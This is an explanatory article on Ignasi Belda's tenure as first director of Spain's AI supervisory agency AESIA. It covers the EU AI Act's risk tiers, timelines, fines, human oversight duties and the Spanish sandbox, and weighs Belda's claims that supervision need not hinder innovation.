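# Ignasi Belda on AI risk, trustworthy AI and whether regulation hinders innovation

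## Who is Ignasi Belda, and what was their job at AESIA?

Ignasi Belda is a Spanish computer engineer and entrepreneur who served as the first director general of the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), the state agency in A Coruña that supervises artificial intelligence (AI) in Spain. Belda held the post from June 2024 to 6 January 2026. During that time, the European Union's AI Act came into force and its first rules began to apply to companies. Belda's public remarks as director concern the risks of AI, trustworthy AI and the complaint that regulation slows innovation. The remarks are few and mostly short, and they are easier to judge with some knowledge of the law Belda had to apply and the powers AESIA had at the time.

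### Career and appointment

Belda holds two doctorates, one in applied AI and one in science and technology law. *Ignasi Belda*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, credits Belda with founding six international AI companies. MiWEndo Solutions, which Belda founded in 2019, has developed a device meant to improve the detection of malignant polyps in the bowel, and Belda taught biomedicine at a university in Barcelona, according to UIC's *Dr Ignasi Belda, new director of the Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency*. For two years Belda also ran the Barcelona Science Park, which IAPP describes as a public company with 110 employees and revenue of 18 million euros.

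The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Function (2024) described the selection in *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General*. The call opened on 8 April 2024 and drew 106 candidates. A committee of experts assessed some of them on their technical experience in AI, management skills, legal knowledge, ethical perspective and professional contacts. The committee advised the agency's president, Mayte Ledo, who was also secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Ledo proposed Belda to the governing board, which agreed on 12 June 2024. The official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published the appointment under the name Ignacio Belda Reig in *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024).

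The director's formal duties are to design the agency's strategy, carry out its budget, supervise its staff and coordinate with the rest of the sector. But in June 2024 the agency still had to recruit most of its staff, and its headquarters, La Terraza, needed fitting out over the summer. When the minister, José Luis Escrivá, presented AESIA to the public a week after Belda's appointment, Belda was at a European meeting on AI in Brussels, according to the government's news page, La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024).

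### How the AI Act works

Belda's job centred on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. The Act is a European product-safety law that applies directly in every member state. Companies that put an AI system on the European market, and organisations that use one in their work, have duties that increase with the harm the system could do. These duties apply wherever the developer is based.

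The Act's stated purpose includes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI", meaning AI that serves people and respects their health, safety and fundamental rights. The Spanish bill that would implement the Act, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), traces the idea of trustworthy AI to a European Commission expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. The phrase states an aim, so companies can comply only with specific duties, such as human oversight, which means a person must be able to understand a high-risk system, watch over it, and override or stop it. Belda quoted the Act's purpose in *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), an interview with the insurer's magazine MAPFRE Global Risks, though the English version wrongly gives the phrase as "human-reliable AI".

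The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk.

- Prohibited uses are those whose harm to people the law treats as unacceptable. The digital ministry's release on the Spanish bill, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), gives the example of a chatbot that picks out users with a gambling addiction and steers them, by subliminal techniques, to a betting site.
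- High-risk systems may go on sale only if they meet strict duties, because they can affect health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is one case. The National Law Review also lists education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.
- Limited-risk systems carry duties of transparency. A company whose software produces synthetic images, sound, video or text has to mark the output as artificial.
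- Minimal-risk systems, such as a spam filter, face no special duties of this kind.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have their own rules outside the four tiers. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's changes, lists the office's larger enforcement role among the main changes. The office can now order inspections of the operators it supervises and impose daily penalties on those who resist, of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover.

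Fines depend on how serious the breach is. The maximum for a prohibited practice is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above 500 million euros, so one with a turnover of 2 billion could be fined up to 140 million. For small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of 5 million euros risks at most 350,000. For breaches of most other duties, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover.

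The duties have different start dates, several of which the European Union moved in 2026. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to its recitals, the dates changed because technical standards were late and some member states were late in setting up their authorities, which together had made compliance heavier than expected. The current timetable is as follows.

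| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; the chapter on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including marking by systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions; marking by generators already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
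| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The two new prohibitions cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A provider also breaks the law by selling a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. Member states also have more time to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test an AI system against the rules before selling it. The new deadline is 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA.

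The high-risk duties had not begun when Belda left office. They were originally due on 2 August 2026, and the decision to delay them came half a year after Belda left. The rules for general-purpose models did begin while Belda was director, but enforcing them was the European Commission's job. The eight prohibitions were the main obligations in force that AESIA might have policed during Belda's time there.

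### What AESIA could and could not do

The government adopted AESIA's statute, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), in August 2023, when the AI Act, which the agency applies, was still a proposal. The preamble presents this as preparation for future duties and describes plans for voluntary supervision in the meantime, through quality seals for responsible AI.

Under its statute, AESIA must advise, train and raise awareness among public bodies and private companies. It must also supervise, inspect and sanction, to remove or reduce risks to people's integrity, privacy, equal treatment and other fundamental rights. Its many tasks include a voluntary certification scheme, the energy efficiency of AI and the detection of gender bias. Much of this work is promotion, which helps explain why Belda, when asked in the interview about AESIA's functions, mentioned awareness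 and training before supervision.

AESIA has its own legal personality and, under its statute, technical independence and full autonomy in its work. But it is part of the government and answers to the digital ministry through the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, who is automatically the agency's president. The president chairs the governing board, breaks tied votes, proposes the director and is the agency's highest representative. Belda therefore ran AESIA day to day under a member of the government whose wider brief included promoting the Spanish AI industry, and a director in that position would be unlikely to attack government policy in public.

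AESIA's statute leaves medicines and medical devices to the health authorities, and labour relations to the labour ministry and its inspectors. Belda pointed out in the interview that general-purpose models are handled at the European level, and the Spanish bill excludes them for the same reason. Under the bill, existing authorities would remain responsible for products such as toys, vehicles and machinery. The data protection agency would oversee biometric identification and border management, and the judiciary's governing body would oversee AI in the courts. La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), a set of government slides, assigns finance to the Bank of Spain and to the securities and insurance supervisors. AESIA would oversee most of the remaining stand-alone high-risk uses, such as employment and education, and would serve as the single point of contact and the single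 place to file complaints.

It is less clear whether AESIA can fine anyone. Its statute includes the word "sanción", but the statute is a royal decree, which the government adopts without a vote in parliament. According to the bill's preamble, only a norm with the rank of law can define offences, grade the penalties and decide which body may impose them. The bill would do all of this. Maximum fines would range from 500,000 euros or 0.5% of turnover for the mildest breaches to the European maximum for the most serious. The cabinet sent the bill to Congress on 26 May 2026, and members had until 30 June to propose amendments. In August 2026 the documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados still described it as a bill before the committee on economic affairs.

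El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026), a news article of 16 September, gives a different account, stating that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to 35 million euros since August 2025. That date probably comes from the AI Act, whose chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025. But the chapter requires member states to lay down their own rules on penalties, and a year later Spain had only a bill. The preamble is the better authority, because the government would be unlikely to ask Congress to confer a power that its agency already held.

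Under Belda, AESIA could thus advise, train and look into cases, but it almost certainly lacked a sound legal basis for issuing fines. In the interview, Belda described the agency's methods as continuous market monitoring with random checks, and responding to complaints from the public, other authorities and the European alert system. Such checks could uncover a banned practice, but Spain had no schedule of penalties to back them up.

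### Departure

The governing board accepted Belda's departure on 18 December 2025, effective 6 January 2026. The gazette notice, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), records a unanimous vote and describes the departure as "a petición propia" (at Belda's own request), but gives no reason. A companion notice in the same gazette names Alberto Gago as director from 7 January 2026. Gago came from the secretariat of state, after working there on the Spanish sandbox and the creation of AESIA.

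In its statement on the handover, AESIA (2025) credited Belda with setting up the organisation in A Coruña, where it expected to have 55 employees by the following quarter. It also mentioned active participation in about twenty European working groups, help with the first sandbox, and a channel for citizens that had received more than 500 enquiries. The statement is an employer's farewell and leaves out anything that went badly, but it describes an agency still being built and mentions no inspections or sanctions.

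No announcement of a new post for Belda has surfaced since. A conference listing, Informa Connect's *Ignasi Belda*, shows Belda as a speaker at an AI regulation forum in Brussels in September 2026. It still gives Belda's title as director general, a post Belda left in January 2026, so the entry may well be out of date.

### Occasions on which Belda spoke or wrote

The law kept changing, so the date of a remark matters. Its form also matters because some of the words in print were reported by other people.

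- 2024: a talk at a university, which survives in a report of the event.
- 2024 to 2025: brief remarks at institutional visits during the directorship.
- 2025: a short introduction in a journal, in Belda's own words.
- 2025: a session at the IAPP Europe Data Protection Congress with the title "Who is Regulating the AI Act?". IAPP lists Belda as a speaker but gives no text.
- 22 January 2026: the interview in MAPFRE's magazine. It appeared sixteen days after Belda left office and still calls Belda director of AESIA. Belda speaks in it of "our main lines of work", so the conversation probably took place before the departure.

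## What risks does Belda see in AI, and how should people be protected?

Belda says most AI poses little or no risk, and insists that people stay in charge of it. Most of Belda's statements on the subject come from the January 2026 MAPFRE interview and a report of a talk at Carlos III University in 2024.

### Risks and rights in the MAPFRE interview

When MAPFRE Global Risks asked about the main risks, Belda listed the AI Act's four tiers, with general-purpose models as a separate category. Belda then said that most AI systems "present limited or no risk" and can help with global problems, such as the climate emergency, disinformation that threatens democracies and rapidly growing inequality. In that answer, Belda gave no example of a harmful system and didn't rank the dangers.

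The second half of the answer is close to the European Commission's standard description of the Act. The Commission also states on its introductory web page that most AI systems pose limited to no risk and can help solve many social problems. But it adds that if nobody can find out why a system reached its decision, a person turned down for a job or a public benefit may be unable to show that the decision was unfair. Belda mentions no comparable harm, at least in the published answer.

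AI can also do harm in two of Belda's three examples, disinformation and inequality. It can help to detect disinformation, but it also makes false images and text easy to produce. A biased hiring system can widen inequality. The Act has rules on synthetic content and hiring software because of such harms.

Asked which rights AESIA protects, Belda quoted the AI Act and AESIA's statute. The AI Act passage provides for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The statute adds equal treatment and non-discrimination, "particularly between women and men". Discrimination is the most specific harm in the interview, though Belda gave no example. A typical case would be a program that ranks job applicants after training on a company's past hires. If the company mostly hired men, the program can learn to prefer men.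 Belda ended his answer by saying that AESIA "always advocates for human supervision of AI".

### Do 85% of AI applications carry little or no risk?

Belda said at Carlos III University that about 85% of AI applications carry low or no risk. That leaves about 15% in the high-risk and prohibited tiers. In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk, and Belda's figure may well come from the top of that range.

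The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, reached less clear-cut results in 2023. It classified 106 AI systems used in companies and found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk. It could not classify the other 40%, mostly because the draft law was vague about critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. Depending on how those systems were eventually classified, the low-risk share could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. The upper figure is close to Belda's. In a separate survey of 113 European AI start-ups, appliedAI and its partners found that 33% expected their products to count as high-risk.

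These results don't refute Belda. appliedAI works with companies that would bear the costs of the law, and start-ups' guesses about their own legal category are weak evidence. Both studies also used drafts of the Act. The final version lets a provider treat some systems in sensitive areas as not high-risk, for example if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people don't qualify. The exemption should lower the high-risk share, so 85% is plausible, but nobody has counted how many systems on the market are high-risk under the final rules.

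The percentage is also a poor guide to how much harm AI can do. A credit-scoring system at a large bank counts as one application even if it affects millions of customers.

### Should a person always take the final decision?

Belda said in the talk that a human should always take the final decision. The AI Act requires less than that. Its Article 14, on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems, and it requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

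- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but they don't have to approve every result. A bank could let high-risk software reject loan applications automatically and still comply with Article 14, as long as trained staff monitor the software and can reverse its decisions.

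European data protection law comes closer to Belda's position. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. One exception is when the person has given explicit consent, but they can still ask for a human to intervene. The AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

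"Always" therefore overstates the law. It is also impractical for much of the harmless 85%, such as spam filters, where a person would have to approve each verdict. Belda probably had important decisions about people in mind. Even for those, a known weakness of requiring a human decision is that an employee who must approve hundreds of recommendations an hour will tend to approve nearly all of them without really deciding. The argument in favour is that a named person remains responsible and can notice circumstances not covered by the software. Belda's wording in the interview, "human supervision", is closer to Article 14. Article 14's duties had not begun to apply when Belda left AESIA, so the agency could recommend human oversight but not yet demand it under the Act.

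Belda's successor, Alberto Gago, said in September 2026 that AI is not "desbocada" (out of control) because a human always decides whether to deploy it (La Región, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”*, 2026). Belda's principle is stricter, because a person can approve a system once and then leave thousands of decisions to it.

### Jobs and cheap intelligence

Speaking at Carlos III University, Belda also said that some jobs, such as taxi driving, will disappear. Others, such as family medicine, will adapt, and new ones will appear.

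The taxi example is hard to reconcile with the principle that a person should make the final decision. Taxi drivers will disappear only if cars drive themselves, and then no person decides when to brake. The two are compatible if "final decision" means something broader, such as an operator's power to take a car off the road.

Belda (2025) makes an economic argument that could support the prediction. In *AI think... therefore AI am*, a one-page introduction to an issue of *Mètode Science Studies Journal*, Belda argues that a technological revolution occurs when the marginal cost of some element of production (the cost of one more unit) becomes negligible. The steam engine made energy affordable, electricity and the internal combustion engine made energy cheap to transport, and the internet made information cheap to transport. Belda writes that AI now brings intelligence into production and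 services "at minimal cost".

Belda doesn't apply this idea to employment in the introduction. But if software can supply a skill cheaply, employers have less reason to pay a person for it. Cheap intelligence could also increase demand for the related work that people still do, as may happen with doctors. It isn't possible to tell from the theory alone which effect will be larger in a given job.

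The introduction mentions other subjects, including the persuasive power of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the ethical and regulatory questions they raise. These are the topics of articles by four other specialists, so they should not count as risks Belda identified. Belda's own text refers only to "challenges and opportunities".

The AI Act does little to protect people from losing their jobs to AI. It regulates software that selects, manages or dismisses workers, but it doesn't stop a company from replacing its staff with software. AESIA could mainly offer training to a taxi driver worried about work, because labour relations were outside its remit.

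### Random checks and complaints

Belda said in the interview that AESIA's random checks would help the agency "gauge overall compliance with the law". Random selection suits that purpose. If inspectors checked 100 systems picked at random and found that 10 broke the rules, they could estimate that about 10% of all systems do, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. But the method requires a reasonably complete list of systems to choose from, and no such list exists for the whole market. Random checks would also miss most offenders.

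Complaints can lead an agency to those offenders, but people can complain only if they know or suspect that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software ranked the applications. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, but that duty is now due to take effect in December 2027.

AESIA's citizen channel received at least 500 queries under Belda. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025) describes them as queries about the proper use of AI, so they were not necessarily complaints. It doesn't state whether any led to an investigation.

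### Inspectors and fines

In 2024 Belda promised a corps of inspectors for early 2025 and described fines as a deterrent, not a source of revenue. A fine deters a company if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If a banned practice earns a company 1 million euros and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine has to exceed 20 million euros. Large maximum fines can therefore make up for infrequent inspections, but only if the authority can impose them.

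La Voz de Ibiza reported that the government had told Congress, in a parliamentary answer, that AESIA would start inspections on 2 February 2025 and gain full powers to impose sanctions on 2 August. The answer was only a forecast, but it may explain why El Plural later wrote as if AESIA could already impose fines.

AESIA was also at an early stage when the inspections were due to begin. ESMARTCITY (2025) reported on 17 February that its employees had been working from home and were only then moving into the headquarters in A Coruña. The agency had only recently published its website. The government had expected it to have 80 employees by 2025, but it still had fewer than 55 at the end of that year.

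Other authorities might need those employees too. According to the economic assessment of the draft Spanish AI law, quoted in a report by AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, the law would have no effect on the budget, partly because other supervisors could agree with AESIA that it would handle the most technical parts of their work. AESIA would then have to share its specialists with several other bodies while running its own checks.

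It is unclear whether the inspectors started work under Belda. The ministry did not mention any in its statement on the handover, and since it was praising him as he left, it would have had good reason to mention inspectors if they had been working. AESIA is even less likely to have issued fines, because Spain had no law on penalties. Without fines, it had to rely mainly on persuasion, although Belda expected them to be a deterrent later.

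### Training so that "no one is left behind"

Belda spoke more often about public training. In the interview, he said its purpose was to ensure "that nobody is left behind". He had used almost the same phrase in November 2025, when he visited a research centre at the University of A Coruña. According to CITIC's *UDC’s ICT Research Center welcomes AESIA Director, Ignasi Belda* (2025), AESIA was developing an "ambitious" plan to promote an AI culture in Spain and spread access to the technology, "so that no one is left behind".

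The centre's director, Manuel González Penedo, replied that it had experience with young people, older adults and small firms, and that the two institutions could explore working together. The plan was still in development less than two months before Belda left. In the interview, Belda also mentioned an "ideas laboratory" that would represent society as a whole and anticipate the effects of AI, but said AESIA was still involved in creating it.

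Training could make the other safeguards work better, because people who understand where companies use AI are more likely to recognise a problem and complain. But training is a weak safeguard on its own, because an applicant who knows that hiring software can be biased still cannot inspect it and needs an authority that can.

### Generative AI

Belda's only specific remark on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, was in the interview, where he said that models such as Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini come under European supervision. That is broadly correct, but national authorities can still supervise some products built on such models. For example, if a Spanish company used another firm's language model to build a program for ranking job applicants, the program would still be a high-risk system, and AESIA would supervise it under the Spanish bill.

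Belda's known remarks do not address deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) or the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. By June 2026 Belda was director of AI at the Bank of Spain, according to Tech Barcelona's *Tech Spirit Breakthrough 2026* (2026). Its short account of a conversation at that event covers Belda's description of how the bank already uses AI in many of its processes, but includes nothing about the risks.

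## Does supervision hinder innovation, according to Belda?

Belda's answer was no. In the 2024 talk at Carlos III University, he argued that a supervisor can help companies innovate by making the law cheaper to follow. He offered four tools for this: a voluntary sandbox, 16 plain-language guides, an advice office and a national certification centre. The sandbox and the guides now exist, though the ministry led the work on both.

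### The argument of the 2024 talk

Belda started from the view that Spain must not miss the "tren de la innovación" (innovation train). He said that companies fear bureaucracy more than fines. A supervisor that wants them to innovate and obey the law should therefore reduce the time and money they spend finding out what the law requires and proving that they meet it. Belda concluded that anyone who expected AESIA to put up barriers had misunderstood its aim, which was the opposite.

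The remark about bureaucracy makes economic sense. *IA, Europa, España y el dilema regulación-innovación* (García Mexía, 2025), a critical article by a Spanish parliamentary lawyer, cites a European Commission estimate that the AI rules will cost companies with more than 50 employees at least 100,000 euros. A company with 60 employees and a turnover of 5 million euros that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined at most 3% of turnover, or 150,000 euros. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine is at most 15,000 euros, and compliance costs more than six times as much. An authority can also take the product off the market, but some companies in this position would still be tempted to ignore the law, which is a good reason for a supervisor to make compliance cheaper.

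The conclusion is weaker, because AESIA's aim doesn't determine its effect. AESIA doesn't write the duties, and although it can make them easier to understand, a company still has to do the testing and keep the records.

### The sandbox

Belda promised the sandbox for the end of 2024. In June of that year, AESIA (2024) had listed creating it among the agency's next steps. But according to the law firm ECIJA's *Primera convocatoria para sistemas de IA de alto riesgo* (2024), the secretariat of state for digitalisation and AI set it up with the European Commission. By the end of the year, the secretariat had only opened the call for applications.

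The call closed on 30 January 2025 with 44 applications, and the ministry provisionally selected 12 systems in April. The list is in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025). The ministry wanted variety, so the systems included:

- software that assesses people's creditworthiness from their bank transactions;
- face recognition for crowded places;
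- the ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs;
- an Airbus assistant, built on Google's Gemini, that answers workers' questions about operating instructions.

The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026, five months after Belda left. Eleven systems had completed it, and their providers received diplomas, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The project cost about 4.3 million euros, or roughly 390,000 for each system that finished, although it also produced the guides.

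The ministry's directorate general for AI provided the training and advice. AESIA took part alongside the data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency. In the MAPFRE interview, Belda said that AESIA did its sandbox work "in close collaboration" with the directorate, which is fair, though AESIA was not the organiser.

### A small medical company in the sandbox

Three of the 12 high-risk systems in the sandbox were health products. One came from Tucuvi Care, whose voice assistant, LOLA, phones patients to monitor them. Belda knew this kind of business because he had founded a medical device company.

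1. **Application.** The firm volunteers and describes its system. Under the AI Act, small firms get access free of charge, apart from exceptional costs (European Commission's *Article 58*).
2. **Training.** Public consultants and independent experts explain which duties apply to the product.
3. **Adaptation.** The firm compares its software with those duties and changes what falls short. Suppose the assistant sometimes misses a patient's mention of chest pain. The firm records this as a risk, measures how often it happens and arranges for a nurse to review doubtful calls.
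4. **Verification.** The firm and its advisers check the changed system against the Act.
5. **Exit.** The firm leaves with a record of the work. It still needs a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the law, before it can sell the software as a high-risk product.

The firm gets expert help it might otherwise have had to buy and finds problems while they are still cheap to fix. But AESIA could not approve the product at the end, because its statute leaves medical devices to the health authorities.

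### Does the sandbox lead to a European certificate?

Belda said that passing the sandbox would bring a certificate valid across Europe, but under Article 57 of the AI Act the authority gives the company only an exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities it has completed. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products) must then take these documents "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

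The CE marking opens the whole European market to a product. A company puts it on the product after completing the conformity assessment and signing a declaration that the product complies. Belda may have had the marking in mind as the eventual result, but the sandbox doesn't grant it.

The difference affects whether companies will want to take part. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that a company leaving a sandbox gets no presumption of conformity, so authorities don't have to assume its product is lawful. A company that follows the official European technical standards does get that presumption. Companies might therefore prefer to wait for the standards, especially if they worry about showing confidential work to a regulator. Ahern also warns that national sandboxes may interpret the Act differently, which could lead companies to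 shop around for the most convenient one. Assessors in other countries would then have reason to be cautious about a Spanish exit report.

### The guides, the advice office and the certification centre

Belda intended the guides to spare companies consultants' fees. The digital minister, Óscar López, announced their publication on 11 December 2025, a week before AESIA's board accepted Belda's departure. *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2025) lists two introductory guides and 13 technical ones on subjects such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity, along with checklists. That makes the promised 16 if the checklists count as one guide. AESIA published the guides on its website, but they came from the ministry's sandbox.

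The guides matter more than the sandbox for most companies, because anyone can read them, while only 12 of the 44 applications to the sandbox won a place. They also appeared early enough to be useful, almost two years before the first high-risk duties are now due. But they are not binding and don't replace the European standards. A company could follow all of them and still face an authority that reads the Act differently. A firm with ten employees also probably couldn't work through 13 technical manuals without a consultant. The guides should reduce the consultant's hours, though no figures on savings have been found.

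The closest thing to the advice office is AESIA's citizen channel, a mailbox for queries. It had handled more than 1,200 of them by October 2026, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA alíase coas empresas para converter a IA nun motor* (2026), but the total doesn't separate companies from members of the public.

No national certification centre appears to have opened. Under the draft Spanish law of 2025, as García Mexía describes it, the ministry's AI directorate would instead designate the organisations that assess high-risk systems, and ENAC, Spain's national accreditation body, would evaluate and supervise them, leaving AESIA with neither task.

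### China, the United States and the European model

Belda contrasted Europe's approach with those of China and the United States, and predicted that many American cities would adopt the European model.

China also regulates recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. García Mexía writes that these rules are meant to protect national security and the values of the regime, so they differ from Europe's mainly in their purpose. US federal policy moved away from Europe's soon after Belda's talk. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on safe AI and told federal agencies to remove rules that could slow innovation.

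The prediction has not come true for cities. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, but it adopted that law in 2021, and no wave of similar city laws has followed. States have been more active, and some of their laws resemble parts of the AI Act:

- Colorado passed the closest match in 2024, with duties for high-risk systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. In 2025 its legislature postponed the law before it had taken effect.
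- Texas has banned a few uses of AI and created its own sandbox, under a law in force since January 2026.
- California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They are closer to Europe's rules for general-purpose models than to its four risk tiers.

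These states have borrowed or arrived at some of the same ideas, but none has copied the whole Act. South Korea is a better example for Belda because its law of January 2025 is binding and risk-based, although García Mexía puts the maximum fine at only about 25,000 euros.

### Is Europe's AI governance shaped in A Coruña?

During the visit to the university research centre in November 2025, Belda said that "from A Coruña, the governance of AI in Europe is being shaped". CITIC reports that he cited in support AESIA's part in around twenty European Commission working groups studying how to apply the AI Act and what effects it would have. MAPFRE Global Risks made a stronger claim in the headline of its interview, that Spain is "designing" that governance, but the phrase doesn't appear in Belda's published answers.

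Twenty groups is a serious commitment for an agency with fewer than 55 employees. If each group took up part of a different employee's time, more than a third of the staff would be involved. Spain also had practical experience to offer, because its sandbox began before most countries had one. The ministry wanted the resulting guides to influence European standards.

The evidence suggests that AESIA contributed to European governance and was unusually active for a new agency, but it does not show that AESIA had influence. All 27 member states have representatives on the European AI Board, which coordinates how they apply the Act, and Belda named no guideline or standard that AESIA had changed.

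### Costs that guidance cannot remove

The main objection to Belda's argument is that much of the cost comes from the duties themselves. A guide can tell a company how to test its system for bias, but someone still has to run the tests and repeat them when the system changes.

In *¿Regular para innovar?*, Suarez Puga, a lawyer at CaixaBank, calls compliance a fixed cost that keeps new companies out of the market. A cost of 100,000 euros is 2% of revenue for a company with a turnover of 5 million euros, but 0.002% for one with a turnover of 5 billion. The larger company would probably have more systems to assess and so pay more, but rarely a thousand times more. Complying doesn't protect a company from claims for damages, so it has to budget for those too. Suarez Puga adds that sandboxes take public staff away from ordinary supervision and may bring regulators too close to the companies they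 select.

The article makes two legal mistakes, though neither undermines the argument about fixed costs. It treats high-risk systems as needing an authority's prior approval, and it states that companies in a sandbox can be exempt from their duties. As Ahern explains, the Act relies on conformity assessment instead of official authorisation, and the sandbox cannot relax the rules. However, companies that follow the agreed sandbox plan in good faith are safe from administrative fines.

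Suarez Puga also thinks existing law and competition would deal with most harmful AI, since companies with unreliable products lose customers. Competition works well when the customer suffers from the errors. But the customer for hiring software is the employer, and an applicant the software wrongly rejects can't switch to another product.

García Mexía accepts that some regulation is indispensable but finds Europe's too broad and intrusive, with more than 100 digital laws and 270 regulators. His evidence includes the following figures:

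- In the 2024 Draghi report on European competitiveness, 60% of companies called regulation an obstacle to investment, and 55% of small and medium-sized firms called it their biggest.
- In 2023, 61 notable AI models came from the United States, 21 from the European Union and 15 from China.
- Of the 147 unicorns (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) founded in the European Union between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved abroad.

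The figures on models and unicorns can't show what the AI Act did, because they predate it. Other causes, such as easier access to capital in the United States, could explain them. China also produced fewer notable models than Europe, so stricter European-style rules don't simply correspond to fewer models. The survey is better evidence and supports Belda's remark that companies dislike bureaucracy, but it measures opinions about regulation in general, not the cost of the AI Act.

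The European Union has conceded part of the objection. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, it warned that delays in applying the Act, including missing guidance, could raise companies' costs and slow innovation, according to a document from the Council of the EU. This partly supports Belda, because guidance should lower the costs caused by its absence. But the Commission also proposed extending the lighter treatment of small firms to somewhat larger ones, which makes sense only if the duties themselves are a burden. CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the final amendments widened access to sandboxes and added one at European level. The amendments therefore combine Belda's remedy with some of what the critics wanted.

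### Can rules create trust and demand?

Supporters of the Act reply that clear rules help companies to sell. At the closing of the sandbox, María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, said that regulation promotes competitiveness and trust and does not hold back innovation. Casanovas (2025), a researcher at Spain's national research council, also treats the choice between regulation and innovation as false in the lecture *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*.

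The argument is plausible for products that buyers can't easily judge. A hospital has no simple way to test whether software that phones patients will miss an emergency. If the CE marking shows that a competent assessor has checked the software, the hospital can consider buying from a small company it has never heard of. The rules would then be most useful to newcomers, since established companies already have a reputation. But buyers will trust the marking only if they expect authorities to catch false claims, and Spain had still not passed its bill on penalties in August 2026.

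Most of the evidence on sandboxes comes from financial technology, where regulators have used them since 2016. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) notes that studies suggest sandboxes have reduced legal uncertainty. Ahern cites studies linking them to higher venture investment, but also reports mixed findings on competition and a general shortage of empirical research. Countries keen on financial technology may be more likely both to open a sandbox and to attract investors, so the link doesn't prove that sandboxes increase investment. Some financial regulators also relax their rules for participants, which AI authorities can't do.

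Belda's successor, Alberto Gago, has kept to the same argument. On 20 October 2026 he told a business club that regulation "must become a competitive advantage and not a barrier to innovation", Código Cero reported. Gago said the sandbox had finished without any incident and that this demonstrated that innovation is compatible with fundamental rights. The result shows that 11 selected systems could get through the programme with free expert help, but not what compliance would cost a company without that help or whether any participant gained customers. Better evidence on both won't be available until at least December 2027, when the first high-risk duties begin.
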